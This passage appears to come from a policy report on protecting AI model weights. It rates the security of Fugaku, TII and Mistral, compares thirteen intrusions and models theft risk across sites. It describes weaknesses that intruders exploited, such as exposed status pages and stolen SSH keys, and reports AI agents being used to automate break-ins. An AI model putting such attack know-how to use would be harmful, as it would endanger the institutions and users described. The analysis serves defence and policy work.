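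The certificate covers only the part of the organisation named in its scope, which might be a customer service and not the training cluster. The standard also doesn't set a minimum level of attacker to defend against, so a company could accept the risk of state espionage and still pass. A certificate is therefore good evidence that somebody manages security systematically, but weak evidence of SL3 or above. An assessor should ask for the exact scope and for the "statement of applicability", which lists the measures the organisation has adopted.

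### When silence counts as evidence

Silence about a measure is informative only if a developer that had the measure would normally mention it. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% chance that a centre uses multifactor login. Users need instructions for the second factor, so perhaps 90% of the centres that use one describe it in their public manuals. If a manual doesn't mention it, the assessor divides the share of centres that have the measure but stay silent by the share of all centres that stay silent:

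(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

Centres are less likely to publicly mention hardware limits on how fast data can leave than login controls, because users never have to set these limits up and a centre may prefer not to advertise them. If only 10% of centres with such limits mention them, silence lowers the chance that a centre has them from 50% to about 47%. The percentages are invented, but the contrast with login controls is realistic. An assessor can learn a lot from what a login manual omits, but almost nothing from a lack of public detail about internal hardware.

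### What an assessor could have concluded about Fugaku

The most useful document was RIKEN's *HPC用チェックリスト* (2023), its answers to a standard questionnaire for universities that are choosing a computing service. In November 2023, RIKEN reported that:

- it did not offer multifactor login but was considering one-time codes
- users shared the storage, the network and the nodes through which they reached the machine, and could not have their stored data encrypted
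- it tested the operating system and supporting software for weaknesses every year but did not test applications
- it had no web application firewall, a filter that blocks malicious requests to a website
- a contractor operated the machine
- users could not audit the service, and RIKEN did not publish the results of outside audits.

RIKEN also answered no when asked about intrusion detection and automatic log analysis. Those answers are harder to interpret because the questions were about services offered to users, and RIKEN may have had such tools for its own staff.

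RIKEN wrote in a questionnaire that it had no web application firewall because it provided no content or systems of the kind such a firewall protects. That reason should have caught an assessor's attention, because the same questionnaire gave the address of Fugaku's live status site three times. RIKEN's *Operating Status* sent the public to that site to see how many nodes and jobs were running, and its *Overview* describes another web service, a portal for running programs on Fugaku from a browser. Even if a simple status page may not need a special firewall, someone should check what the page connects to.

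The login instructions clearly described the access zone. Users logged in over the internet with an SSH key, and RIKEN's *Supercomputer Fugaku Startup Guide* (2025) told them to set a passphrase, preferably of at least 15 characters. RIKEN had no way to enforce this. RIKEN's *Login*, a fuller manual available in December 2025, explained that all the login nodes shared the same home and data areas, and showed users how to add keys by editing a file in their own accounts. An intruder who got into an account could add their own key the same way and use it to return later.

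The remaining documents were too vague to support a higher level. RIKEN's April 2026 procurement notice described the purchase only as an update of "security-related systems (such as operating systems)" and gave 15 June as the expected contract award date. The notice was reasonable evidence of spending, but it did not show which systems the update covered or whether the contractor had finished by November. RIKEN's *News & Topics* announced new security regulations in July 2025 and new standards in August 2025 and June 2026, without describing the changes. These notices mainly made the 2023 answers less reliable, because RIKEN might have fixed some of the weaknesses since.

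On this evidence, an assessor could have placed Fugaku between just below SL1 and SL2, since it lacked a second login factor, an SL1 measure, but had had three years for possible improvements. Any more exact placement would have been close to a guess. The assessor could also have ruled out SL3 with fairly high confidence, because project members could read and copy their files directly, with no software in between to resist copying.

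### How the intrusion compared with the documents

| What the documents suggested before November 2026 | What the intrusion showed |
|---|---|
| Public web services were a weak point | Correct: the intruder came in through the status page |
| A stolen login key was the likeliest way in | Wrong: the intruder stole keys only after getting in |
| An administrator could read users' files | Probably correct: the intruder collected 430 keys from users' storage areas |
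| Some users would ignore advice about passphrases | Supported: 233 of the stolen keys, or 54%, had none |
| An intruder might go unnoticed for a long time | Wrong: RIKEN and its contractor noticed within about two days |
| Nothing about a login system shared with Rikyu | The system exposed the details of up to 375 Rikyu users |

The passphrase result is only a rough test, because the guide's advice concerned keys for entering Fugaku, while the stolen keys opened other systems. RIKEN had disclosed that it monitored its network around the clock, remotely outside office hours, but an assessor who focused on the missing tools might have given this too little weight and been too pessimistic about the speed of detection. The contractor's role did prove relevant to the response. 日本時事新聞 reported that RIKEN plans to revise the division of work so that it can act faster in an emergency.

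The most important fact, the connection between the status page and the management network, was missing from the documents. The one clue was in *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026), which describes how Fugaku and several thousand power and cooling sensors send data to databases that supply an interactive dashboard. This description does not establish that the public page used the same databases, but it would have justified asking RIKEN how it separated the two. Asking that would have been more useful than slightly narrowing the range.

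In June, RIKEN (2026) wrote that it expected the new machine, Rikyu, to work with Fugaku, so an assessor should have listed Rikyu as a second site and asked what the two machines shared.

One back-test cannot establish that the procedure works. The status page is easy to notice in hindsight, but a reader in October might have worried about the browser portal instead. Nobody has identified the intruder, so it is unclear how well the break-in supports the rating. A break-in by ordinary criminals would fit a rating of SL2 or lower, but a leading state could have defeated a much better system. Many other academic centres share storage and rely on SSH keys, so they would receive similar ratings despite having no known intrusions. A fairer test would rate 20 centres in advance and count the intrusions over the following years, although some would never become known.

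### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, has published the weights of its main Falcon models, so the procedure applies only to unreleased checkpoints and any models it keeps private.

TII trained its 180-billion-parameter model on Amazon's cloud, which is strong evidence about the security of the buildings and hardware but reveals little about who at TII could open the files. A large cloud provider offers multifactor login, encryption and detailed access logs, but the customer decides how to use them. TII also employs specialists in cryptography and secure systems, which makes good practice more likely, though many organisations have experts whose advice other departments ignore.

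A reasonable estimate of TII's security is SL1 to SL3, with low confidence. TII has shown no public sign of the hardware measures needed for SL4, and most leading companies had not reached that level in 2025. The range is too wide to guide a decision about sharing a secret model with TII. To narrow it, an assessor would need to know where TII now keeps its training checkpoints, how many people can copy them and whether an outside team has tested the controls protecting them. These answers would matter much less for a Falcon model due for publication within weeks.

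### Mistral

Mistral is a private French company and is state-backed only in the loose sense that the state investment bank Bpifrance is a shareholder. It publishes some models and keeps others closed, but it lets business customers run some of the closed models on their own machines. The sites that hold closed weights therefore include those customers' machines as well as Mistral's own systems and its cloud providers.

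There is more evidence about Mistral than about TII. The unfavourable evidence is the 2024 leak through a customer and the theft of source code and training data in May 2026. The theft is direct evidence that criminals could reach valuable files, but not that they could have copied closed weights. Mistral tells customers that it holds an ISO 27001 certificate, which is evidence of at least basic security management in the parts of the company the certificate covers.

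For closed models that customers hold, SL1 to SL2 is a reasonable range. Confidence in the upper limit is moderate, because one customer with ordinary office security keeps the whole arrangement below SL3, even though others, such as a defence ministry, may protect their copies much better. For closed models that never leave Mistral's own systems, SL2 to SL3 seems more likely, but confidence in that range is low.

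The most useful missing facts are how many customers hold closed weights and what protection Mistral requires of them. An assessor would also want to know whether the ISO certificate covers the training cluster and what investigators found about the route the criminals took in May.

### Ratings of company safety frameworks

Published ratings of safety frameworks assess companies' written plans for managing severe risks from their models, not how secure the companies actually are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French nonprofit SaferAI, rated 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best commitment in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

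Protection against model theft is only one part of one of the four areas behind Anthropic's 34%, alongside matters such as how a company identifies unknown risks, so the figure is not a security score. The ratings also cover what companies promised in writing, so a company with strong defences would score badly if its document was vague, and a company could do well with a detailed document that its staff ignored. In the ranking above, a framework is a published security policy.

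Stelling and colleagues gave a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so readers can dispute a score without repeating the whole study. An assessment on RAND's scale should do the same. They also found that seven of the 12 companies earned no points for commitments to internal audit, and that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Assessors should therefore save a dated copy of every policy they rely on.

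Neither TII nor Mistral was among the 12, although both had promised to publish a framework when they signed the voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Their absence is therefore moderately informative, but it suggests that they failed to document and publish plans more than that they failed to protect weights. Bengio and colleagues note that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

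### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains more specific security commitments for models with "systemic risk". Mistral has signed the code, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and OpenEuroLLM's Prelude about 5.5 × 10²³, so both are below the threshold.

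A developer covered by the code has to define which attackers its security should stop, including at least outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. This roughly corresponds to SL3. An earlier draft named SL3 as the minimum, but the final version lets each developer set its own goal and justify it. The code also asks developers to:

- keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights
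- encrypt the weights and require multifactor login for access to them
- limit who and what can reach the weights, and review that access regularly
- screen staff who could obtain the weights, as far as the law allows
- have their security tested, with outside reviewers where needed
- report a serious security breach to the EU's AI Office, normally within five days of learning of it.

The register is the first step of the procedure above, done by the only party that can do it completely. For Mistral, it could replace much of the guesswork about the copies its customers hold.

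A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one. This is sensible for general-purpose models, but it could exempt a model with confidential training data or an unusual ability in one field. The code is also of limited use to outside assessors, because developers send their frameworks and reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where necessary. Assessors can't tell from a company's signature whether it has met the security goal, but the signature is better evidence than a general assurance because a regulator can follow it up.

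California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own commitments, according to Stelling and colleagues. The fines make a false promise more expensive, but few state-backed developers are large enough for the law to apply.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Publishing security information can help attackers choose a target. Anyone could learn from RIKEN's questionnaire alone, for example, that Fugaku had a public status site, no multifactor login and no application tests. There is no evidence that the intruder used the questionnaire, but a centre that saw an intrusion follow its publication might reasonably withhold technical details, as Sakura Internet did after its own intrusion.

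Secrecy has drawbacks too. If the centre publishes nothing, a university deciding where to train a model may know less about its security than an attacker does, because attackers can scan a public website while the university can't lawfully break in to check. Security staff at other centres also lose the chance to find the same mistake in their own systems.

A developer can share the result of a security test without the technical detail. It could publish the date, the name of the testing team, the sites covered, the class of attacker the team imitated and whether the team copied the weights. It could also publish the number of people with direct access to the weights. None of this identifies a faulty server or setting. If the team did copy the weights, the developer could repair the fault before publishing both the finding and the repair, with a fixed deadline so that an embarrassing finding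 doesn't stay secret indefinitely. The funder or regulator would receive the full report immediately.

The US Department of Energy's Inspector General already does something similar in its annual public reviews of unclassified systems, which describe the types of weakness auditors found but omit the locations and the most sensitive details. This protects the sites, but a partner can't tell which laboratory had the problem. A university about to hand over its weights would need the result for the specific machine that would hold them, and the laboratory could provide that under a confidentiality agreement.

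## What the cases share and how the risk adds up across sites

A government can't judge how much the growing number of sites adds to the total risk by rating one developer's security. More sites make at least one theft much more likely, but they add little to the expected loss unless one of them holds weights that a thief can't get elsewhere. In the worked example below, twenty national sites raise the yearly chance of a theft from under 10% to 89%, but the expected loss by only 40%. A single weakly guarded copy of a frontier model adds more to the expected loss than all twenty sites combined.

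### Thirteen incidents compared

The last column of the table is a judgement made in hindsight, based on much better evidence for AIST than for KAERI.

| Incident | Way in | Attacker | What they reached | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku, 2026 | Public status page | Unknown | 430 login keys, user records, possibly research files | Cutting the page off from the management network |
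| European supercomputers, 2020 | Stolen SSH keys | Unknown | Administrator control of some machines | A second login factor |
| ANU, 2018 | Login details stolen by email | A state, according to ASIO's head | Staff and student records | A second login factor; removing an old server sooner |
| AIST, 2017–18 | Guessed email passwords | Unknown | Email, staff directory, unpublished research | A second login factor for email |
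| KAERI, 2021 | Flaw in the VPN | Possibly a North Korean group | Internal network | A prompt update, if one existed |
| JAXA, 2023 | Flaw in the VPN, already public | Probably a China-linked group | Documents and email | A prompt update |
| US Department of Energy, 2025 | Unknown flaw in SharePoint | Possibly a group based in China | A few unclassified systems | Little, except keeping fewer servers online |
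| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Stolen credentials; an outside cloud provider | A group seeking money | Customers' data and, reportedly, unfinished weights | Short-lived credentials; separation from the provider |
| AIST, 2018 | Email from his own account | Senior researcher | Research data | Possibly a review of outside posts |
| Google, 2022–23 | Uploads from his own account | Engineer | More than 1,000 confidential files | An earlier search of the upload logs |
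| Los Alamos, 1993–97 | Tapes | Cleared scientist | Weapons simulation codes | Approval of each transfer by two people |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved download | Unknown | Complete weights | Access without download |
| Mistral, 2024 | Copy given to a customer | Customer's employee | Complete weights of an old model | Access without download |

At least six of the eight intrusions by outsiders involved credentials. Intruders used them to get into the European centres, ANU, AIST and Fireworks AI, while those at Fugaku and JAXA collected them once inside. A second login factor costs little compared with a supercomputer, and AIST's intruder failed to log in to the one system that required it.

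In the five incidents at the bottom of the table, somebody misused access they already had. Too many people could download LLaMA, and too many may have been able to read Google's files. But cutting the number of readers would not have stopped the AIST researcher or Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos, because both needed the files for their work. Neither needed the ability to send or carry the files away unchecked.

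Old equipment made some of the intrusions easier. ANU's intruder worked from a server that was due for removal, and the British and South African centres were running ageing systems when intruders got in. Old equipment was not a factor everywhere. Google's systems were modern, and Fugaku's status page failed because of how RIKEN had configured it.

The evidence on small budgets is weaker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations with longstanding weaknesses for AI to find. 凤凰网 drew a similar lesson from Fugaku, where security took a small share of running costs. Yet Google and the Department of Energy spend far more on security than any university, and both had serious breaches. Several measures in the last column, such as disconnecting a status page or having two people approve each transfer, need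 staff time more than money.

The incidents differ most in what the intruder or insider obtained. Only the LLaMA, Mistral and Fireworks AI incidents involved model weights, and all three happened to companies. In two of them, the developer had given out the copy that later leaked. Intruders entered the public institutes fairly easily, but no institute has reported losing a model. Either the intruders didn't want the models, or they took some and the institutes didn't notice or didn't disclose it.

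Detection times also varied, from about two days at Fugaku to 587 days at Google. For weights, even two days may be too long, because a thief could quietly copy a model like Apertus in less time.

### The calculation

Suppose that each site has a chance p of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, and that the loss would be worth v. If the thefts are independent, then for sites numbered 1 to n:

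chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

expected loss = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The expected loss is the average yearly loss over many years. It depends on both how easily someone can steal the weights at a site and how much those weights are worth, whereas the chance of at least one theft does not depend on their worth.

Nobody has measured p, the chance of a theft, for any site, so the numbers here are illustrative. In this example, five companies hold frontier models worth 100 each, and each company has a 2% chance of a theft. Twenty national sites hold models worth 2 each, and each site has a 10% chance. The value of 2 may be too high, since most national models give a thief nothing beyond what is free to download, but it allows for private data and unreleased versions.

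For the five companies alone, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%, and the expected loss is 5 × 0.02 × 100 = 10. Including the twenty national sites raises the chance to 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 89% and adds 20 × 0.1 × 2 = 4 to the expected loss.

| Sites | Chance of at least one theft | Chance that someone steals frontier weights | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 9.6% | 9.6% | 10 |
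| Plus twenty national sites | 89% | 9.6% | 14 |
| Plus one more site at 10%, holding frontier weights | 90% | 18.6% | 24 |

The last site adds 10 to the expected loss, two and a half times as much as the twenty national sites together, and nearly doubles the chance that someone steals a frontier model. A government that tracked only the chance of at least one theft would worry about the twenty national sites and hardly notice the last one.

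The result depends heavily on the value of the national models. If each were worth 5 instead of 2, the twenty sites would add as much expected loss as the five companies. The sites would add no expected loss if their models were worth nothing, however many sites there were.

The public record allows a rough check on these probabilities. If each of five companies has a 2% chance of a theft each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the lack of any confirmed theft of frontier weights is consistent with the 2% estimate. If each of twenty national sites has a 10% chance each year, the chance of three years without a theft is only 0.2%. No such theft is publicly known, so either many have stayed secret or 10% is too high. The second explanation seems more likely at present, because few intruders would bother to steal weights that they can download, even though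 they may well have a 10% chance of getting far enough into a national site to copy them.

### Where the simple sum goes wrong

Thefts at different sites are not really independent, because sites share software, suppliers and users, and one flaw or one batch of stolen keys can give thieves access to several. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a shared weakness exposes all twenty national sites, and that each site's other risks fall to about 5.3%, so that its total stays at 10%. The chance of at least one theft anywhere then drops from 89% to 71%, because the thefts tend to happen together. The chance of losing all twenty models in the same year rises from practically zero to at least 5%. The expected loss stays at 14, since the average doesn't depend on whether the losses happen in the same year.

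A connection between sites can also raise the risk at each of them, which increases the expected loss. The 2020 intruders used keys from one centre to enter the next, and Jungco (2026), in *Japan Shuts Down Fugaku Supercomputer After Cyberattack*, pointed to the same danger for Fugaku's partners in the Asia-Pacific region. If links to the national sites raised each company's risk from 2% to 3%, the expected loss would rise by 5, more than the national models contribute. An increase that large seems unlikely for companies, which have little reason to accept logins from university supercomputers. It is more plausible for a public laboratory that stores a valuable model on a network its partners also use.

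Attackers have limited staff, so they have to choose targets. Suppose one capable attacker can carry out one serious operation a year, with a 10% chance of success at a company and a 50% chance at a national site. Attacking a company brings an average gain of 10% × 100 = 10, compared with 50% × 2 = 1 at a national site. The attacker would choose a company every year, and the twenty national sites would add nothing to the expected loss. If one national site held frontier weights, attacking it would bring an average gain of 50% × 100 = 50. The attacker would switch to that site, raising the expected loss from 10 to 50.

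Real attackers know less than the one assumed here and may not know which site holds a valuable model. The intruders at ANU and AIST spent months on institutes that had no frontier model. Still, when attackers choose well, ordinary national sites matter less than the sum suggests, and a weak site with an exceptional model matters much more.

The sum counts the same model more than once when several sites hold copies of it. If all twenty national sites held one shared model worth 2, as members of a consortium might, thieves could take at most 2. The expected loss from those sites would be 2 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 1.8 instead of 4. The correction is tiny when there are only two copies. If a company with a 2% risk gives a copy of its frontier model to a laboratory with a 10% risk, the chance of losing that model becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.9 = 11.8%, almost the same as the simple total of 12% and nearly six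 times the risk before the company shared the model.

A thief who already has a frontier model gains no capability from a weaker national one, and perhaps little from a second frontier model. If only the best stolen model counts, the expected loss from the companies is 100 × 9.6% = 9.6. A national model adds to the loss only when thieves steal at least one national model and no frontier model in the same year, which happens in 79% of years. That adds 2 × 79% = 1.6, for a total of 11.2 instead of 14.

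This last correction applies to a single thief, or to a thief who posts the model online for everyone. It doesn't apply to two rival governments that steal in secret, because each gains from its own theft. It also doesn't apply to weights that contain confidential records, because a stolen frontier model would be no substitute for those weights.

Most of these corrections make ordinary national sites less important, but a connection that helps an intruder reach a more valuable model makes a site more important. That is a reason to examine what a national site is linked to as well as what it stores.

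### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

AI-assisted attacks became much more common in late 2026, which probably raised p at many sites at once. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) dated the change to September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post for the NCSC. The change must have been fairly sudden. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing record numbers of patches since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC was describing "a marked rise".

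Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers were using programs security firms had written to direct an AI model through test break-ins requested by clients. They ran the programs on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to closed models. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the best-known program, Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October.

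According to the NCSC, these programs work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. In minutes, they can find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. This is a particular problem for shared supercomputers, where many researchers leave keys in their storage areas, as the Fugaku intruder discovered. Low cost also weakens the argument about limited staff, because an attacker who can try every site doesn't need to choose between them. National sites therefore lose some of the protection they had from being uninteresting.

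However, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The programs are also noisy, so a site that monitors its network should notice them, although later versions may be quieter. The NCSC's assessment covers only the attacks it knows about, which might not include those by a skilled intruder who used AI quietly.

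The NCSC was more worried a week later, on 1 December, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) stated that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest test network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaws. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, one model got in on every run. The NCSC thinks a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and that would include RIKEN's 2023 answers about Fugaku.

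Its advice was to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. A supercomputing centre can take status pages and old servers offline, but researchers need the login nodes to stay reachable. Patching within hours is harder still on a machine full of running jobs. Closing the login nodes while jobs continue, as EPFL did in April, is probably the best substitute.

In the calculation, AI raises p but does not change v. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but will not change their goals. If p doubled at every site, the expected loss from the companies and the twenty national sites would double from 14 to 28. If the companies' better security kept their p at 2% and only the national sites' p doubled, the loss would rise to 18. A national site with frontier weights would add another 20 in either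 scenario. The second scenario fits the NCSC's evidence better, since the attacks it describes succeed mainly where basic precautions are missing. AI may therefore widen the gap in risk between well-run and badly run sites.

### Four choices for a government

A government that wants a capable model for itself or its researchers can publish the weights, protect them, share a secure site with other countries, or rent access to a company's model. To compare these options, suppose the government has one site with a 10% yearly risk and a closed model worth 20, on a scale where a frontier model is worth 100. Its expected yearly loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2.

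| Choice | What changes in the calculation | Expected loss from theft | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | v falls to zero for a thief | 0 | Nobody can recall the model; rivals get it too |
| Protect to a stated level | p falls, here to 2% | 0.4 | Staff, equipment and slower research |
| Pool with four similar countries | Five sites become one; v rises there; p should fall | 0.4 for each country if p falls to 2%, or 2 if it stays at 10% | Less national control; years of negotiation |
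| Rent | The government's own site disappears from the sum | 0 | Fees and dependence on a company |

The zero for publishing is misleading if v stands for harm and not just for what a thief would gain. A model that could help someone build a weapon does the same harm whether its user stole it or downloaded it, and publishing makes the download certain. A government should therefore publish a model only when v is already close to zero because free models can do as much. This is true of Apertus and most of the other national models, so publishing them adds very little harm and saves the money that protection would take. Versions that contain confidential data and models still awaiting their final safety tests need separate treatment.

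Protection lowers p, but it has to cover every copy. If the government and a partner each held the model at a site with a 10% risk, the chance of losing it would be 19%, and lowering the risk at the government's site to 2% would reduce that only to 11.8%. The government can test security against a stated level, such as RAND's SL3. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier attack tests second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness. Some of that paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, but the ranking is plausible because a test costs much less than the harm that could result from wrongly believing the weights are safe.

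They also ranked partnerships between governments and companies on AI security sixth in importance. The paper argues that no single company can handle state attackers, and that public money should fund measures a company can't justify commercially. This applies more strongly to a university, which has less money and no revenue from the model. For a small country, protecting one model against leading states may cost more than developing it did.

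*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies pool their efforts and train frontier models with companies at a few facilities with extensive security. In return, members would get access to scarce AI chips. Belfield argues that such a project could be more secure and legitimate than separate projects run by large companies or single states. Building such institutions could take decades, though a pilot project would come first.

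The table's figures for pooling assume that the five countries build one model worth 100 instead of five worth 20 each. The five separate models had a combined expected loss of 5 × 2 = 10. Pooling cuts this to 0.02 × 100 = 2 if the shared site has a 2% chance of theft, but leaves it at 10 if the chance is 10%. Pooling therefore helps only if the shared site is harder to enter, and it may well not be if researchers from all five countries have direct access to the weights there. A single theft would also expose everything the five countries had pooled. Attackers who choose carefully would put more effort into stealing a model worth 100 than one worth 20, so some of the extra security would only offset the extra attention.

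Belfield's proposal also concerns a different kind of model from most in this field. It covers training runs too expensive for any university or startup, and it assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models. Countries that build small models for their own languages gain much less from joining. Some of them started their projects to avoid depending on foreign partners, and a programme led by the United States would make them dependent again.

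Renting gives a government access to a stronger model than it could build, with no weights to guard. The company's own site still adds to the total risk, but it would do so whether or not the government rented. A thief who steals a government employee's login can run up bills and perhaps read past conversations, but can't copy the model. If the company installs a copy on the government's machines, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, there is one more site holding frontier weights, and it needs protection to match.

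One drawback is that somebody else can end the service. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer, including any government that relied on them. The government's questions also pass through the company's systems unless it pays for a separate arrangement, and researchers can't study or retrain a model whose weights they don't have. A government could reduce the risk of losing service by keeping a free model ready on its own machines, which would be weaker but would keep working.

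Few governments need to make the same choice for every model. A country could publish a general model for its language, protect a version adapted to its migration or health records, and rent a frontier model for tasks that neither can do. Only the adapted version would need strong protection, and a small team could probably keep it on one server.
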